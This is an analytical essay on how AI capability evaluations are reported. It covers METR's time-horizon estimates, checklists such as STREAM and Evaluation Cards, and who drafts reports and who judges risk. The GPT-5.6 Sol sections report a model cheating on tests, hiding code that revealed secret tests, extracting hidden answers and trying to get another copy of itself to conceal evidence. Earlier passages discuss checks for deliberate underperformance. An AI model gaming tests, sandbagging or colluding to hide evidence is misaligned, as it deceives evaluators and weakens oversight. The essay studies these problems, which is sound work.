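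For the first, METR tried OpenAI's Codex software and got a time horizon of under an hour, though not on exactly the same tasks. For the second, staff read many failed runs and removed seven problematic tasks they found, which raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR points out that this check is biased, because staff looked for faults only in failed runs. Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by a similar proportion, so the comparison between the models hardly changed. The estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, when those tasks were removed and all cheating was counted as success.

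Deliberate underperformance was the hardest to rule out. METR examined the model's reasoning in 81 runs. Its monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier tests, so it could have missed some cases here. METR admits that its evidence is weak and that it might not have found direct signs of underperformance even if the model had been holding back.

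This part of the report would make a good template because each check produces an alternative value, and METR then says whether that value would change the conclusion. A drafter could run the checks and enter the values, but an assessor has to choose the checks and decide how far the estimate could move before the conclusion no longer held.

### How the forecast turned out

METR added the later OpenAI models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its public chart in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 on April 10, in time to test the forecast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which implies about six hours for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's playbook reports that GPT-5.4 also came out at about six hours once METR discounted cheating. The figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are both well below the 13 hours 25 minutes that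 METR had given as its worst case for April.

Six hours is also close to the result of extrapolating the faster of METR's two trends. Starting from 2 hours 42 minutes, doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours after five months, while doubling every seven months gives about 4.4 hours.

The comparison is loose because METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, though it kept the same method, and in March corrected a mistake in the statistical fitting. In April, Lee gave GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, up from 2 hours 17 minutes on the old tasks. If the new suite raises all scores by about a third, the old worst case corresponds to 17 to 18 hours on the new scale, and the OpenAI models were even further below it.

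Still, the forecast has passed only an easy test, because an upper bound meant to hold 97.5% of the time should usually hold even if the reasoning behind it is mediocre. The chart also covers only released models, while METR's forecast covered anything OpenAI might have built internally. The forecast applied only to OpenAI, and a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.6, came close to the worst case two months early, reaching 12 hours in February with an interval from 5 to 66.

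METR could hardly have measured a breach of the 20-hour bound if one had occurred. When METR (2026) announced the new suite, it acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". In May, it added a notice to the chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### One model, three time horizons

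METR got such a measurement in June 2026 from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon under three rules and got very different results. The table lists them alongside the figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR gives them.

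| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | 11.3 h (5 to 40 h) |
| Cheating runs dropped | Not given | 71 h (13 to 11,400 h) |
| Cheating counts as success | 3 h 50 min | Over 270 h |
| Extent of cheating | 14 of 385 runs | Highest rate of any public model tested this way |
| METR's view of the result | Good enough to extrapolate | Not robust under any rule |

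An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the evaluator drops the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. When a suite has few long tasks, a few cheating runs can change the estimate substantially.

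The records don't show whether the model could have solved the tasks without cheating, so each rule depends on a different assumption. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly. Dropping them assumes that the remaining runs are representative, but METR found that this left no data on several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work.

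Under the middle rule, the top of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time human work, so the data barely limit how high the estimate could be.

### Where the risk conclusion came from instead

Even so, METR does not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It bases this risk conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it infers that the model is not far beyond the best existing systems.

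This inference is reasonable, but it has weaker support than the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the earlier report, METR measured the model itself and used OpenAI's scores as a cross-check. For Sol, METR's test failed, so the conclusion depends largely on the developer's scores and on the trend. The trend can't replace the missing measurement, because METR needs a measurement to know whether a model is on trend. That was one reason it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

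METR also draws some reassurance from the misbehavior. Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI noticed incidents and shared them with METR. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. One objection is that detected incidents reveal little about undetected ones, and METR notes that Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. Two experts could interpret the same high rate of cheating in opposite ways, and readers could not tell from a number in a table which interpretation the report had adopted.

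### What a form with one box would hide

If a template had a single box for the 50% time horizon, a drafter following METR's standard rule would correctly enter 11.3 hours. Compared with the roughly six hours for GPT-5.4 in the spring, this would look like ordinary progress. Readers would not learn that another defensible rule gives a figure six times as high, or that METR trusted none of the results.

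Adding a second box for the confidence interval would not solve the problem, because the interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen the scoring rule. The choice of rule was the main uncertainty here. The interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, so it excludes both 71 and 270.

A better form would have fields for the scoring rule, the value under each reasonable alternative, the number of runs the rule affects, and the reasons to distrust the result. METR gave the number of affected runs for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but not for Sol. The form should also show the longest time horizon the suite can measure reliably next to the result, so that readers can see that "over 270 hours" is far beyond the suite's limit of 16 hours. Drafters could fill in every field except the reasons for distrust.

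The template must also allow the answer "no reliable value". METR publishes a time horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable, and by August 2026 it had not added GPT-5.6 Sol to its chart. If a template had required a value in every field, METR would probably have entered 11.3.

Finally, the template needs a separate field for the evidence behind the risk conclusion. Otherwise readers will assume that METR based its conclusion about Sol on the time horizon printed above it.

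Publishing all three values seems to have worked in at least one case. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* made the score's dependence on scoring rules its headline and explained that the higher figure lay outside the test's reliable range. The public chart gives more prominence to a single value. Lee observes that readers see the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 only if they hover over its dot, and he thinks the 12-hour score did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress. David Rein of METR had to insist publicly that when the staff call the measurement extremely noisy, "we really mean it".

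### How to put a result in one line

METR (2025) had faced this problem in its trial with programmers, and described its thinking that August in notes on scientific communication. At one extreme, an evaluator could publish only the lesson it believes readers should take away. But if its view is wrong, it will play down the results that should have changed its mind. At the other extreme, it could publish only the data and let readers decide. This avoids imposing its views, but makes readers who are in a hurry or know little about the subject more likely to misunderstand.

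METR tries to give the most accurate description possible at every length, from one sentence to the full paper. It thinks that if it leaves out the summary, others with less knowledge will write one.

The hardest decision was how to title one chart. METR first considered the paper's title, which a drafter could have copied in, but it did not state a result, and METR expected many people to see only the chart. METR also considered emphasizing that the developers had overestimated how much AI would speed them up. This finding had stronger evidence than the slowdown itself and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. METR decided to state the slowdown anyway because it was a real, measured effect and partly conflicted with METR's earlier research on time horizons, which made it more important to report plainly. Staff then added a lot of context to the title and subtitle, such as the developers'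 experience and the size of their projects.

METR also noted that many people had understood its original time horizon paper as a claim about all tasks, when METR meant only software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post. The institutes also risk being misread when they put caveats under "future work". The one-line summary needs an assessor at least as much as the risk conclusion does.

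### The Claude Opus 5.5 summary

METR (2026) handled the text of its most recent model report differently. METR drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's system card on September 22, 2026. METR discloses this process in an opening note, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed. The note also lacks the assurance METR gave about OpenAI's review, that it had altered no conclusions or tone. A template could require the evaluator to list any substantive edits by the developer.

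In the report, METR asks whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access for testing and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular AI research and development competition and a task drawn from a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR says it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its own policies.

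That limit matters when the developer cites the work. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures do not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". A hurried reader could conclude that outside experts had confirmed that Anthropic was below its threshold, although METR had expressly not set out to confirm this.

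Six weeks later, METR reviewed internal data and staff interviews and found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This does not necessarily contradict the system card, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computers.

Tasks with rated answers are also becoming more common in METR's other work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR's update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations,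 and METR's researchers scored the designs.

The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two verdicts are hard to reconcile without knowing where METR set the bar. The score for these designs is an expert's opinion, so the drafter has no result to report until an expert has judged them. With coding tasks, a program usually produces the score and experts check the suspicious cases.

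## Checklists of what an evaluation report must disclose

The joint reports of the US and UK institutes had fixed sections but still obscured some caveats and left out the cyber specialists' opinions. A reporting checklist specifies which facts a report must disclose, such as how many questions the model answered and who graded the answers, but leaves the report's order and argument open. METR could meet such a checklist while arguing for a conclusion about risk, and the institutes could meet most of it without arguing for one.

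*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Developers can use the checklist when they write system cards, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a card contains enough detail to assess the tests.

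### How STREAM works

STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that evaluators can score. It isn't sufficient for red teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful answers out of a model, or for uplift studies, though an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift. For example, evaluators should report what they did to stop people in the comparison group from using AI tools at home after a day of working without them.

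All the information has to be in one document. For example, a developer's system card fails the criterion if it omits human experts' scores on a benchmark, even when the benchmark's designers have published those scores in their own paper.

STREAM grew out of an earlier checklist by one of its authors, Luca Righetti. The three lead authors each extended his list independently, then merged their versions. They revised the merged list after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people used a near-final version to score two model reports, which showed where its wording was unclear. The authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, whose biology benchmarks appear in several system cards.

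The final version has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions, origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, how well graders agreed |
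| Model elicitation | 3 | Version tested, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The risk conclusion and its evidence, what would have changed it, a short-term forecast, time available to consider the results, disagreements |

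The checklist has separate criteria for human and automatic graders, and for tests with and without a human comparison, so normally at most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to a single test.

For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirements, a full point for also including the further details, and nothing if it misses any part of the minimum. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if the developer fully satisfies every criterion.

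Developers may leave out dangerous or confidential details without losing points if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms this in the report. Readers still have to take the missing details on trust, but they no longer rely on the developer's word alone.

STREAM includes a three-page template of sentences with blanks to fill in. The developer completes one part once per model, covering threat models, versions, standard test settings and the risk conclusion, and the other part once per benchmark. Evaluators may change the template or ignore it. STREAM also suggests that outside evaluators who built a test fill in the items on its construction, because they know the test best.

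Each criterion also has a "gold standard" example of reporting, which often goes beyond what full credit requires. In the example on disagreement, three of eight safety staff object to an invented model's risk rating. An outside panel backs the rating by two votes to one, and the company's leaders keep it but agree to retest the model sooner. A drafter could write this up from meeting notes only if someone had recorded the dissent.

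Even the examples contain the kind of slip that affected the joint reports. One gives a score of 47.3% from ten runs, and another gives the same score and interval but describes the score as the mean of five runs. Each entry is complete by itself, and a reader would notice the conflict only by comparing them.

### Full marks for a weak test

The table fills in eight of the STREAM criteria for a hypothetical, deliberately mediocre evaluation in which a model has to find mistakes in written laboratory procedures.

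| Criterion | Entry that earns half a point | Addition that earns the full point |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling a capability out | A low score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at fixing procedures. | The cutoff is 40%, the average for biology undergraduates. We chose it after seeing the results. |
| Number of questions | The model answered 80 questions. | We drew them at random from a set of 200. |
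| Check on the automatic grader | Two biologists with doctorates checked its grades. | On a random sample of 20 answers, their agreement with it was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55). |
| Uncertainty | The model scored 65%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 75%. | The score comes from one run. |
| Human experts | Nine cell biologists with doctorates took the test. | We recruited all of them by email from one university department, which may bias the sample. |
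| Risk conclusion | We judge the risk to be low and will release the model with its usual safeguards. | Our experts' conversations with the model influenced us more than this test did. |
| What would have changed the conclusion | A score above 80% would have led us to a higher risk rating. | We did not register this in advance. |
| Time to consider the results | The safety team had little time before release. | It had three days. |

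Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance.

A drafter could copy most of these entries from the test records, but an assessor would have to supply the cutoff, the risk conclusion and the result that would have changed that conclusion. All eight entries earn full points, although the developer ran the test once, picked its cutoff afterward and gave its safety team three days. If the nine biologists averaged 58%, readers would also learn that the model did better than the experts, and could ask why the company still called the risk low.

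### Three system cards from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three published reports with STREAM to see how far developers already met the standard. All three researchers had helped write the checklist. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. The companies published the reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the study shows what developers disclosed without it.

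For most of the benchmarks, two analysts separately scored every applicable criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report.

No report came close to the standard. OpenAI's reporting was strongest on a test about laboratory protocols, where it at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risks. Anthropic reached at most 11 of 23 on any benchmark, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

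The companies had different gaps, however. When Reed and colleagues took the best performance on each criterion from any of the three reports, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met, eight of them fully. A developer could therefore have improved its report considerably by adopting its rivals' practices. For a virology test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included. A drafter can do much of this work, for example by finding the number of questions or the experts' scores in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

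Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. The most notable gaps were sample questions, full details of how evaluators prompted and equipped the model, and the results that would have led to a different risk conclusion. Developers may have feared that publishing sample questions or test methods would help attackers, or that the questions would leak into later models' training data. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the dangerous parts of a question and having an outside body vouch for the methods.

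It is harder to fix a report that doesn't state what would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain what combination of results would have raised its overall rating. A company that weighs its evidence case by case may not have a rule for combining results, so a drafter would have nothing to copy, and an assessor would have to work out before testing what would change her mind. The researchers recommend that the company publish in advance an indicative set of results that would change the conclusion, which it may revise later.

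A single missing detail can change how readers interpret a result, as one case study shows. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of SecureBio's virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which looked like no progress. SecureBio later used its recommended form, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier form had probably reached their ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed which form it used, but not how that choice might affect the result.

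Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to its chart, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a caption, so the comparison on that test favors the model. A drafter who copied the experts' average from SecureBio's paper would have completed the checklist item but misled the reader.

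Applying a checklist also takes expertise. STREAM aims to keep personal judgment to a minimum, yet Reed and colleagues found that deciding whether a report met a criterion "unavoidably required some subjective judgement". Their sample is small and now dated, and they had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Filling the fields by machine

Developers may leave so many items blank partly because filling them in takes effort. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues argue in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) that forms evaluators complete by hand duplicate work already done for system cards and have rarely caught on. Their alternative is software that collects published information and shows what is missing. By June 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper).

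The software draws on three kinds of source:

- For benchmarks, a language model reads papers and data repositories and writes a description of each test's purpose, data, scoring and limitations. Another program checks the description against the sources.
- For results, the software imports records from a shared database. They include the score, the test settings and whether the model's developer or someone else ran the test.
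- For models, it takes details such as release date and size from public catalogs.

It then matches model names, since "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" may be the same model. It also records which part of a benchmark each score belongs to and which scoring rule produced it. For example, "0.994 on MATH" for GPT-5 is recorded as accuracy on the advanced section of a particular version of the test.

People have very little left to enter. Ghosh and colleagues reserve one field for developers to fill in voluntarily, which is for whether a model or benchmark is still in use or has a successor. That field was empty for every benchmark in the collection, as was the field for a link to a plan registered before testing.

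But the software can fill so many fields partly because its designers left out information that published documents seldom contain, such as trial runs and decisions made before a test. It also does not judge whether a score is acceptable for safety, because that depends on the jurisdiction and the intended use. Under the proposed division of labor, the software can replace part of the drafter's work but none of the assessor's.

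Ghosh and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum length of the model's answers was missing in 95.6% of cases, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing in 93.9%. None of the records for tests of agents described the agent's plan or limits. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers supplied none.

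The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 descriptive fields filled, the equivalent of three. The paper attributes such gaps to public reporting, but its own software probably explains much of this figure. The software had automatically written descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest 11%. The low median may therefore mainly show that the software had not yet processed most benchmarks, whose papers could be informative. Similarly, a developer may have given the missing test settings in a system card without the shared database picking them up.

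The collection gives stronger evidence of disagreement between sources. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of the 181 sets of comparable scores from several organizations, the scores differed by more than five percentage points. GPT-5's scores on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge test, one organization reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so a gap that wide may mean that the two organizations tested different models under one name, which a person would have to check.

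### What official bodies ask for

The Canadian institute's guidance, AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, belongs to a series by members of an international network of government institutes. It applies to developers, government bodies and independent evaluators alike, and recommends that all of them disclose at least five things:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
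- what they measured and how
- which model or system they tested, with its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflict of interest

STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts of interest, though METR's note on its agreement with OpenAI shows how much one can tell readers.

The guidance also covers what evaluators should hold back, including dangerous test questions, methods of getting past safeguards, and large parts of any test set that developers might otherwise train on. It suggests different versions of the report for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who needs to know the vulnerabilities to fix them. So one evaluation may need several reports, each with its own checklist.

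AAIMES Network expects evaluators to use report templates more often and points to one by the American institute. It also warns that rigid formats could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. It refers readers to NIST's document 800-2 for further advice on disclosure and considers its own proposals consistent with that document.

NIST is also preparing a draft standard for the documents that companies publish about their models and datasets. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first public version, released in July and open for comment until September 16. NIST plans to submit the final version to an American committee that takes part in international standard-setting. Use of the standard would be voluntary, and requirements marked by words such as "shall" would apply only to companies that claim to conform.

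The draft covers any organization and any type of AI model, so it is much broader than STREAM. But it defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes separate filters that screen a model's answers. Evaluators who test safeguards often test those filters. Amironesei and Dunietz also define the role of "documentarian", a staff member who coordinates the documents and their release and may have other duties. According to the draft, many people in industry, who would benefit from easier paperwork, told NIST they expect standard documents to take less time, effort and expertise to write and read.

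McCaslin and colleagues note that tests of dangerous capabilities are a key part of the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who follow the code could therefore use a checklist like STREAM to report those tests.

These efforts differ most in how they treat the risk conclusion. STREAM requires developers to state their conclusion, explain which evidence counted most and describe how the conclusion affected their decisions. The Canadian guidance recommends disclosing what readers need to interpret a result but does not ask evaluators to judge the overall risk. Evaluation Cards do not include such a judgment. Part of the difference comes from who writes the report, since an outside evaluator may not know the developer's release plans or the model's other protections.

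### Complete reports of poor evaluations

A developer can disclose everything these checklists require about a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report can meet STREAM even if its evaluations or risk assessments are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders can see the flaws, and they warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Ghosh and colleagues assign no grades or pass marks because they fear that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, though they admit that they can't fully prevent this.

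The argument for disclosure checklists is that readers can find flaws only in what they can see. OpenAI's virology result supports this. The company had disclosed that it used the easier form of the test, so a reader could suspect that the equal scores meant little. But disclosure was not enough to confirm the suspicion. Someone had to know the benchmark well enough to recognize the problem, and SecureBio had to run both models again on the harder form. No outsider could do the same without access to a test that only the developer has, such as Anthropic's set of 33 questions about biological weapons.

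The checklist would also miss some failures. Several STREAM items apply only "where applicable", for instance when expert recruitment could have biased the sample. If the developer doesn't mention a bias, an outside scorer usually can't tell whether there was none or the developer left it out. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions may not affect the score. The automatic descriptions in Evaluation Cards have a related weakness, since the software checks whether a statement is accurate but not whether it leaves out something more important.

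Specific checklist questions help. To get full credit under the detailed version of STREAM, a developer must confirm whether it has reported the most worrying score it obtained under any test condition. A similar item that also covered scoring rules would stop a drafter from entering only METR's standard time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. The item on disagreements would give an assessor a place in the report to record doubts.

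If the points were added up, a developer could gain several through clerical work while leaving its risk conclusion unexplained, because reporting the number of questions is worth as much as justifying the conclusion. Requiring full marks on every criterion avoids that problem, but none of the three developers in the 2025 study came close, and companies that expect to fail anyway have little reason to start with the difficult items.

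## Who drafts a report and who judges the risk

A developer or evaluator can complete every item on a disclosure checklist without naming the person who decided what the results mean. Reports and job advertisements from METR and the American and British institutes give a partial account, in which work is divided by function, by project and by who has to approve the text. None of them describes junior staff writing the sections and senior staff writing the risk conclusion.

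### What the evaluators document

US AISI and UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately but interpreted the findings together. They identify the report's writers only as "staff".

METR's 2026 job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* combines testing and judging risk in one role. The new employee runs models on tasks, checks the results, and writes up conclusions for system cards, risk reports and regulators. METR also wants "great takes on what matters for risk", but the requirements lean toward drafting. METR requires software engineering, speed and attention to detail, including the ability to spot bugs in transcripts (the step-by-step records of what a model did). It lists research judgment and strong writing only as "nice to haves". A good tester could therefore take the job and leave the hardest conclusions to colleagues. Job titles wouldn't show this division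 of work, because METR's website gives 27 people the same title, "Technical Staff".

METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* is a job advertisement for both researchers and research stream leads. Leads also need management skills, but METR wants all applicants to notice "important but subtle methodological limitations" and write great papers.

METR once had a junior tier. *METR is hiring*, an older, undated notice, describes research assistants who helped the evaluation researchers by building tasks, trying out agent designs and reviewing how agents performed. Many of that year's assistants had already become full researchers, and METR valued the arrangement partly as a way to find out who suited a longer-term job. In another old advertisement, METR looked for a generalist to lead the engineers who build its tests, ideally someone who could quickly learn to oversee experts in very technical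 fields, so the manager might know less about the subject than the people on the team.

The American institute, CAISI, also combines testing with interpretation. Its *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* designs and conducts tests and helps lead collaborations "to conduct and interpret" them. One job on its Frontier Assessment team includes developing evaluation methods, tracking threats to national security and producing briefings. The higher of that job's two grades requires experience in designing research methods and leading technical teams. For a job on its standards work, CAISI counts "leading reports" as experience toward the higher grade. This weakly suggests that senior staff take charge of reports instead of waiting for finished drafts, though it comes from a different team.

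The British institute has the clearest hierarchy, but it is a hierarchy for approving reports. AISI's *AI Model Evaluations* advertises for a strategy and delivery lead to run testing exercises with AI companies, overseen as necessary by a Grade 7 official (a middle manager in the civil service). The lead must also ensure that ministers and senior civil servants across government agree to the reports. Few ministers are specialists in biology or hacking, so their agreement is not an expert judgment of risk. The scientific work happens alongside this process. AISI's *Research Scientist* describes a research unit that brings together scientists, engineers and delivery staff, so the work is divided by function.

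Age doesn't reliably indicate who has authority. Xander Davies was leading a red team at the British institute at 25, when he spoke to The New York Times for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His team had recently taken about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips.

Job advertisements describe the work an employer hopes someone will do, but the writing may be divided differently in practice. Two METR documents provide firmer evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the three of them spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behavior, so readers know whose judgment they are getting.

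The other document is METR's review of Anthropic's risk report on automated research. A small team at METR received confidential material on March 6, 2026, and sent Anthropic an itemized list of disagreements on March 25, a draft review on April 14 and the finished versions on April 27. The team had therefore listed its main judgments almost three weeks before it shared a draft. The proposed division of labor reverses this order, since most of the text is finished before the expert starts to judge.

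### From test records to sign-off

An organization could divide the work in six steps. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 20 network break-ins and succeeds at nine. In two of the nine, it got in just by finding a password that the task's builders had left in a log file by mistake.

1. Test records. The engineers who ran the tests give the drafter the transcripts, scores, settings and prompts, with a list of every run they restarted or discarded. The prompts matter because, as METR (2026) notes in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, their wording can influence how often a model cheats. Anything the engineers noticed but didn't write down, such as a server that crashed during three runs, is lost at this point.

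2. Filled sections. The drafter completes the template and reports nine successes in 20, or 45%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 66%. If she relies on the automatic scores, the two lucky passwords disappear into the total. Without them the rate would be 35%.

3. Evidence table. The drafter lists each claim the report might make next to the findings for and against it, where each finding is in the records, and any developer assurance behind it. She can easily leave out a finding that fits none of the claims.

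4. Assessor's conclusion. The assessor writes how likely and how severe the harm is, names the rows of the table she relied on, and states what result would change her mind. If she has seen only the table, her conclusion inherits all its omissions.

5. Challenge by a second reader. Someone who took no part in the tests gets the table and the transcripts and writes a short conclusion before reading the assessor's, because a finished draft can sway a reviewer. The two then compare. If they settle an objection in conversation, someone has to write it down or it will vanish.

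6. Sign-off. A named person accepts the report for the organization, after the developer has checked it for confidential material and any officials have agreed to it. People who never saw the evidence may edit the text at this stage, and a phrase such as "with no active defenders" can drop out to save a line. The assessor should therefore approve every change to the conclusion and the summary.

METR's review of Anthropic includes a good model for the evidence table. For each of Anthropic's claims, METR rated the quality of the argument and the adequacy of the information separately from whether it agreed with the claim. Based on outside evidence that included its own tests, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it found significant problems with Anthropic's argument. A single column marked "supported" would not have shown both findings.

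The same review shows how a summary can lose information. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially chose something other than the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned in correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An assessor who had only the summary would have counted that person as a no. The lowest answer also covered every probability below 50%, so even an accurate summary would have been weak evidence that the risk was very low.

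METR adds that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result toward low risk. The same bias could arise at step 5 if second readers question alarming conclusions more rigorously than reassuring ones.

### What 480 senior hours can buy

Separating drafting from judgment appeals mainly because it saves expert time. In an invented example, an organization has 480 hours of senior staff time to spend on reports.

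| Arrangement | Senior hours per report | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| A senior does the whole report | 60 | 8 |
| A senior writes only the conclusion | 12 | 40 |
| The same, but half the drafts need 20 hours of rechecking | 22 on average | 21 |
| The same, but every draft needs 20 hours of rechecking | 32 | 15 |

If a share q of the drafts needs rechecking, the number of reports is

N = 480 / (12 + 20q)

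Even in the worst row, the organization produces nearly twice as many reports as before. Rechecking would have to take 48 hours per report to cancel the gain. However, the total work doesn't shrink. If a junior drafter needs the same 48 hours that the senior saves, 40 reports take 1,920 junior hours, and inexperienced staff would probably take longer.

The formula also assumes that someone knows which drafts are doubtful. A wrong number in a tidy table looks no different from a correct one, so the organization might think the second row applies to it when the fourth does. It would then publish 40 reports without knowing how many were wrong.

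The value of the split depends on how many reports an organization produces. METR lists nine model reports from 2025. At the invented rates, they would have taken 540 senior hours without the split and 108 with it, a useful but modest saving of about eleven working weeks for one person. The more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 would have taken over 2,400 hours without the split and about 480 with it. METR's need for the split may also grow. In its advertisement for evaluation staff, METR writes that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require.

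### Distance from the tests

Another argument for the split is that the person who writes the conclusion should have no stake in the tests. Someone who has spent months building a set of tasks has an incentive to believe that it measures something important, so a separate assessor can more easily report that it doesn't.

Separating drafting from risk judgment probably has some merit, but people can also admit that their own work is unreliable. METR, for example, told readers to distrust the time horizons that its own task suite gave for GPT-5.6 Sol. An organization that rewards such admissions may gain little from separating the roles.

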